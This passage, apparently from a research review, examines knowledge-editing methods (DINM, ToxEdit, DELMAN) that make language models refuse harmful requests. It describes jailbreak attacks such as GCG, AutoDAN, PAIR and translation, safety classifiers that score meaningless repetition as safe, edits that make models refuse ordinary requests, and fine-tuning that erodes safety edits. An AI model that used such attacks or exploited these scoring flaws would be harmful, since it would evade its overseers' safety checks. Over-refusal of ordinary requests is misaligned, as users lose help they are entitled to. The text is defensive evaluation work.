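Tuning may explain some of the damage on LLaMA3. Lu and colleagues kept each method's original settings, but the 2024 paper had none for LLaMA3, and DINM's learning rates for LLaMA2 and Mistral differ by a factor of fifty. The DS score of 82.89 on LLaMA3 is also odd because it is lower than all four DG scores, although the query used for the edit should be the easiest to defend against. But tuning cannot explain everything, because DINM's inventors chose the settings for LLaMA2, and its DL is still only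 13.55.

That result is hard to reconcile with "relatively minor". The re-test's safety scores for LLaMA2 and its TriviaQA and XSum scores match the 2024 paper's to two decimal places, so it adds no independent evidence on those measures. It does add a measurement of ordinary requests, and on those the edit changed nearly everything. DINM's KL term was supposed to prevent this, but it is computed on only one harmless answer per edit, with the correct text supplied at every step, whereas a model that writes freely can go wrong at the first word.

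The re-test also shows that DINM's results vary between models. Its average DG was 73.95 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, far below the 96.84 that Wang and colleagues reported for the related Mistral-7B-v0.1. On the newer model, FT-L raised DS from 8.44 to 81.61, slightly above DINM's 81.33, but it did not improve protection against other requests, as average DG went from 20.63 to 19.75. FT-L's DL was 95.40, so an edit can leave harmless answers almost unchanged and still generalize poorly.

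### Why meaningless text counts as safe

The safety classifier labels every answer either safe or unsafe. An answer that just repeats the same words counts as safe because it contains nothing harmful. In the formulas for DS and DG, the classifier receives only the model's answer, so it cannot check whether the answer is relevant to the request.

Wang and colleagues had already found that their classifier marked repeated sentences as safe, and Lu and colleagues saw the same with FT-L and WISE, an editor that keeps its changes in a separate memory. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* later named the problem pseudo-detoxification. The classifier's label is defensible, since a model that prints one word forever is harmless. But such a model would score close to 100 on DS and on all four versions of DG, so a high score doesn't show that the model still works.

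### ToxEdit's remedy and its price

ToxEdit leaves the original matrix in place and uses an edited copy only when a request looks harmful. To recognize such requests, Lu and colleagues train a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, once for each layer. They keep the layer where the classifier does best, which falls between layers 10 and 15 in all three models. They then edit a copy of that layer's matrix for ten steps. With $W^{V*}$ for the edited copy, the feed-forward block becomes

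$$\text{FFN}(x) = \begin{cases}\sigma(x^{\top}W^K)\,W^V & \text{if the detector finds the request safe}\\ \sigma(x^{\top}W^K)\,W^{V*} & \text{if it finds the request unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

DINM's rule picked layers 29 to 32 in LLaMA2, so a late layer is evidently not necessary for a high safety score.

| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Average DG | DL | Fluency | TriviaQA | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
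| Original | 32.97 | n/a | 7.89 | 64.83 | 25.81 |
| FT-L | 90.57 | 64.65 | 6.42 | 63.03 | 25.51 |
| WISE | 78.10 | 61.41 | 5.64 | 62.99 | 25.90 |
| DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 | 1.20 | 62.98 | 25.18 |
| ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 | 8.07 | 62.69 | 26.09 |
| ToxEdit, no detector | 99.29 | 6.71 | 2.47 | 57.28 | 25.06 |

The last two rows are the most informative. When Lu and colleagues removed the detector and sent every request through the edited copy, the average DG rose slightly while DL fell by almost 89 points. The edit itself is about as destructive as DINM's, but the detector preserves the model's ordinary behaviour by limiting which requests go through the edited copy.

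The older measures would have shown neither this success nor DINM's failure. ToxEdit scores slightly lower than DINM on TriviaQA with LLaMA3, and on XSum with LLaMA2 it scores 19.37 to DINM's 20.22. Lu and colleagues suspect that their edited models refuse some of the questions in these tasks.

Lu and colleagues trained ToxEdit's detector on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts from SafeEdit's training split, whereas DINM needs one item. The training split shares no questions or attack prompts with the test split, but GPT-4 wrote the questions in both from the same category descriptions. This gives ToxEdit an advantage it would not have with real users.

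To test how much the detector depended on SafeEdit's own prompts, Lu and colleagues trained it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources. The safety scores stayed near 100, but DL fell to about 65. They describe this as better than earlier methods, though FT-L scored almost the same on the same model, at 64.65. They had also found that the detector works nearly as well with fewer SafeEdit prompts, so the drop probably comes more from the change of source than from the smaller number of prompts.

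A rough calculation turns these DL scores into false alarms. Suppose that a harmless request scores 100 when it goes through the original matrix and 6.71, the score without a detector, when it goes through the edited copy. If a share $p$ of harmless requests sets off the detector, then

$$\mathrm{DL} \approx 100(1-p) + 6.71\,p.$$

A DL of 95.36 implies that about 5% of harmless requests trigger the edit, and a DL of 65 implies about 38%, which would make a chat model very frustrating to use. Both figures assume that the model answers the same way each time and that wrongly flagged requests fare no better than average, but they give a sense of scale that the similarity score doesn't.

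ToxEdit also still repeats sentences in some cases, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Its protection depends on the detector's training examples. When the researchers trained the detector without any attack prompts, DG otherAQ fell from 98.74 to 74.40, because a harmful request that the detector misses goes through the original matrix, as it would in the unedited model.

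## Whether the safety lasts

Unlike ToxEdit, DINM changes weights that every request passes through. Wang and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO only steer activity around the weights that produce harmful text, so a new attack prompt can steer it back through them. They argue that DINM makes those weights less harmful, which leaves less for an attack to reactivate.

Wang and colleagues describe DINM's changes as permanent, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the description in a review of earlier work. But SFT and DPO also make permanent changes to a model's weights, in the sense that the changes stay until someone alters the weights again. If DINM's safety lasts longer, the difference has to appear when someone attacks the model in a new way, edits it again or trains it further.

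### Erasing harm or steering around it

The evidence for the claim comes from Mistral-7B-v0.1. Wang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last hidden state and predicts whether a text is toxic. The probe amounts to a direction $p$ in the space of hidden states. The matrix that DINM edits holds thousands of vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ that it can add to the hidden state, and the researchers took their average cosine similarity to the probe as the matrix's toxicity:

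$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{v_i\cdot p}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

They also measured the matrix's inputs on SafeEdit's 1,350 test queries. SFT and DPO barely changed the matrix's toxicity but shifted its inputs considerably. DINM lowered the toxicity by 2.72% and left the inputs unchanged.

The zero follows from DINM's design. Let $x_\ell$ be what reaches the feed-forward block of the edited layer $\ell$ for a given text, and let a prime mark the edited model:

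$$k_\ell=\sigma(x_\ell^{\top}W^K_\ell)\quad\text{depends only on weights that come before } W^V_\ell,$$

$$\text{DINM changes only } W^V_\ell,\ \text{so}\quad k'_\ell-k_\ell=0 \text{ for every text.}$$

Training the same matrix to make the model more abusive would also give a zero. SFT and DPO were not guaranteed a zero, because they trained weights that come before the matrix.

The measurement also leaves out the suffix prompt, a sentence that changes no weights and so can only work by changing the activity inside the model. The suffix prompt alone accounts for about half of DINM's gain, so DINM as Wang and colleagues use it also does a good deal of steering.

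The 2.72% reduction is small, leaving about 97% of the matrix's toxicity by the same measure. It is also doubtful that the probe detects the right thing. Wang and colleagues trained it on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which people had labelled for abusive language. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Jigsaw comments for four models, including Mistral-7B, and found that the words closest to each probe's direction were mostly swear words and insults. An answer explaining how to sell stolen art can be polite, so a matrix could become less similar to such a probe without losing anything that helps with the crime.

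The result also needs a control, such as an edit of the same size that teaches something harmless, to see whether the similarity still falls by two or three percent. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical and acknowledge that their data and method of analysis may limit their account of it.

If the paper is right that DPO leaves harmful weights available to the next attack, DPO should do badly on new questions in new attack prompts. On Mistral, the model the probe results come from, DPO raised the score for that case from 45.55 to 91.85. DINM reached 94.48 with the help of its suffix prompt. The gap is wider on LLaMA2, at 87.37 to 77.28, but the Mistral result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bypassing harmful weights generalizes poorly.

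### What DPO does inside a model

The contrast between erasing and bypassing relies on an earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which attributed DPO's effect mainly to a few toxic neurons becoming less active. A neuron here is one position in the vector that enters a feed-forward block's second matrix. Its activity determines how much of one particular vector the block adds to the hidden state.

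Yang and colleagues, a team that includes Andrew Lee, tested how much those neurons explain. They trained each of four models with DPO, then went back to the original model and set only the toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. If these neurons were the whole story, toxicity should have fallen as far as it did with DPO. The researchers picked the 256 neurons in each model whose vectors were most similar to the probe:

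| Model | Share of DPO's toxicity reduction that the 256 neurons explain |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Roughly half of them moved the model away from the toxic direction and half moved it closer, but the net effect was a reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activity of every neuron that moved the model away, toxicity fell about as much as with DPO, and it fell further on Mistral and GPT-2 Medium.

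These results weaken the idea that DPO bypasses one harmful region, but they support half of Wang and colleagues' case. DPO hardly changed the neurons' vectors, and Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities remain "merely thinly masked", so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. But if the capability and the mask are both spread through the network, editing one matrix in one layer is unlikely to erase the capability either. The study measured toxic continuations of text rather than answers to harmful requests, so it bears on SafeEdit only indirectly.

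### Real refusals and repeated words

An edit should at least make the model refuse, whatever it changes inside the model. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Ming Dong, Shiyi Tang and colleagues tested whether edits do this on six models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge safety and added a repetition detector, which flags an answer if one token dominates it, repeated phrases cover most of it, or it ends in a loop.

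They first edited each model with DINM on 50 SafeEdit items, using a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ and ten steps. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition, a clear case of pseudo-detoxification. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

That learning rate is DINM's published setting for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, but it is fifty times the one for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Wang and colleagues published no settings for the other four models. Mistral's collapse in this test is therefore weak evidence about DINM as its inventors ran it.

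Dong, Tang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from $1\times10^{-5}$, the published Mistral setting, to $1\times10^{-3}$, and the number of steps from 1 to 15. On Mistral, stronger edits reduced unsafe answers but increased repetition. With the smaller learning rates, unsafe answers fell gradually as repetition rose, but levelled off before the model became safe. The other models behaved similarly, except that Qwen2-7B again showed little repetition under DINM. This result is more damaging than the first test because it suggests that, on most of these models, no setting gives both safety and fluent text.

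However, a repetitive answer can still be a refusal. The answers that Wang and colleagues print from their own edited Mistral model often say several times that selling stolen art is illegal. The repetition detector would probably count such an answer as a failure, along with one that repeats a random word, even though the first responds to the request. Counting the two kinds separately would show how much of DINM's apparent safety comes from refusals and how much from a model that has stopped working.

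### Several edits in one model

SafeEdit resets the model after every edit, but a developer would want to keep each fix and add another when a new attack appears. Wang and colleagues left this to future work. Dong, Tang and colleagues tried it with ten randomly chosen SafeEdit items. They applied each DINM edit to the already edited model and tested it on all ten items after each edit. They counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. If the fixes accumulate, the number of failures should fall with each edit.

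This test uses the learning rate and number of steps that gave each model the fewest failures after single edits, so the results do not depend on the high rate in the first experiment.

| Model | Learning rate and steps | What happened as edits accumulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | $1\times10^{-4}$, 14 | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | $5\times10^{-5}$, 6 | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | $5\times10^{-5}$, 2 | Severe repetition |
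| Ministral-8B | $5\times10^{-5}$, 12 | No collapse into repetition, but more unsafe answers |
| Qwen2-7B | $5\times10^{-4}$, 13 | Improvement at first, then decline after more than eight edits |
| Qwen3-8B | $5\times10^{-4}$, 13 | Severe repetition |

The learning rate times the number of steps is a rough guide to the size of an edit. For Mistral, this product is $1\times10^{-4}$, the same as in DINM's published setting, but the model still broke down.

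The test used only one set of ten items in one random order, so a single bad answer can interrupt an otherwise steady decline. Dong, Tang and colleagues reply that a robust method should not depend on the order. That is reasonable, and severe repetition in three models is more than one bad answer. DINM's KL term may also offer less protection here. If each new edit is compared with the model just before it, small changes to harmless answers can add up without the term measuring the total.

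Edits unrelated to safety can also weaken it. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) made increasing numbers of factual edits to Llama2-7B and tested it on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, which covers hate speech. With most editing methods, a few dozen edits made the model less safe, although many methods scored better again at 100 edits.

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), a separate team from SafeEdit's, report a more hopeful result with DELMAN, an editing method they designed for repeated use. DELMAN returns to the approach of ROME and MEMIT and supplies the missing subject by using GPT-4 to pick out the harmful word or phrase in each request. It then changes the weights in layers 7 and 8 so that the word leads to a fixed refusal. A KL term on neutral questions, such as what the word means, is meant to keep harmless uses of the word working.

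Wang, Weng and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-chat four times in a row, each time for a different category of harm. The overall attack success rate fell after each edit, and no category already edited became more vulnerable. The attack in this test was GCG, which searches for a string of text that breaks a particular model. In their wider tests they also used AutoDAN, another search-based attack, and PAIR, which rewrites the request. They took the editing data from HarmBench and tested on HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. The average attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama-2 and from 82.1% to 6.7% on another model, Vicuna-7B.

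DELMAN shows that consecutive safety edits can coexist, but it leaves open whether DINM's edits can. The DELMAN team used neither SafeEdit nor DINM as a baseline. They ran the consecutive edits only on a Llama2 model, and Llama2 is the only family on which DINM's accumulated edits worked. They describe their evidence of stability as preliminary. Their choice of attacks is an advantage over SafeEdit, whose fixed attack prompts cannot test the edited model against an attacker who adapts to it.

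### Editing in nine languages

An attacker can also translate a request. To test this, Dong, Tang and colleagues built mSafeEdit from 60 SafeEdit items and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. They used Gemini to translate all 100 items from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese.

When the researchers edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently across languages and types of input. DINM did much worse on the other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some cases the edit made the model less safe. Even the English results differed from those the researchers had seen when choosing the settings, because the test items were new, so settings that suit one sample of attacks may not suit another. When they edited in English and tested in other languages, most models again gained little,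 and Qwen2-7B was the main exception.

Qwen2-7B is the best evidence that DINM can work as intended. Two annotators labelled its answers by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives the number of unsafe answers out of 100:

| Language of the test | Before editing | DINM, same language | DINM, edited in English | FT-M, same language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 88 | 3 | n/a | 29 |
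| Chinese | 90 | 3 | 2 | 82 |

FT-M is a variant of FT-L, the single-layer fine-tuning baseline. DINM's advantage over FT-M is very large here, and edits in English protected the model in Chinese as effectively as edits in Chinese did. The human counts agreed closely with Gemini's, so the results are not an artifact of automatic classification. Repetition doesn't explain them either, since the team chose Qwen2-7B for this check because it repeated itself least.

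The result is only a partial vindication. The counts appear to cover the same queries that the team used for the edits, so they correspond to DS rather than DG. Dong, Tang and colleagues also did not measure whether the edited model still helps with harmless requests, so an edited Qwen2-7B that refused everything in fluent English and Chinese would produce the same table. Lu and colleagues did measure this for DINM, but on three other models.

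### Further training

Developers routinely fine-tune a model for a new task after its release. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a DINM-edited language model and then tested whether it still refuses harmful requests. The closest evidence on language models is about edited facts.

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited facts in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, and compared how well it retained 50 edited facts and 100 facts from its original training. All the edits had succeeded at first, but after fine-tuning the model generally kept fewer of the edited facts than of the original ones. Llama3-8B gave a similar result. Accuracy on the original facts was about 80% both before and after fine-tuning, so the extra training mostly hurt the edited facts.

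In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generally weakened the edits, though in some combinations it barely did. In one case, 25.27% of the edits that had worked on GPT-J stopped working. On Llama2, the success rate of 1,000 edits made with the AlphaEdit method fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA training and to 24% after full fine-tuning.

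The two studies differ on whether a developer can protect an edit by not training the edited layer. Wen and Zhang found that it helps. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, the model kept edited facts just as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues trained every layer of Llama2 except the edited ones and found that the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60%. When they trained all the layers, the rate was 91%.

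Either finding suggests that DINM is vulnerable. On Mistral it edits the last layer, so freezing everything up to the edit leaves no later layers to train. Training any earlier layer changes the input to the edited matrix, even if the matrix is frozen. Wang and colleagues observed the same shift in activity with SFT and DPO. If training can make a model bypass harmful weights, it can presumably make a model bypass DINM's edit too.

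Over-refusal could make the problem worse. If a DINM-edited model declines ordinary requests, a developer who fine-tunes it on helpful answers will have to train that out, and this may also remove its refusals of harmful requests. On the other hand, refusal is a broad behaviour rather than a single fact, so it might survive fine-tuning that erases an edited fact. The language-model experiments can't settle this, because neither study tested refusals.

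The closest test of whether a safety edit lasts was done on image generators. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes an edit that raised the number of safe images from 28 to 36 and cut unsafe ones from 10 to 2. LoRA fine-tuning partly reversed the effect. With a second generator, FLUX, 43 images counted as safe after the edit, but 12 of them no longer counted as safe after fine-tuning.

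The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could edit a model with DINM, fine-tune it on harmless data and repeat the DG tests, with and without the suffix prompt. Models made safe with SFT and DPO should go through the same fine-tuning for comparison, because ordinary safety training is fragile too. Yang and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others showing that fine-tuning can weaken such training even when the user intends no harm.
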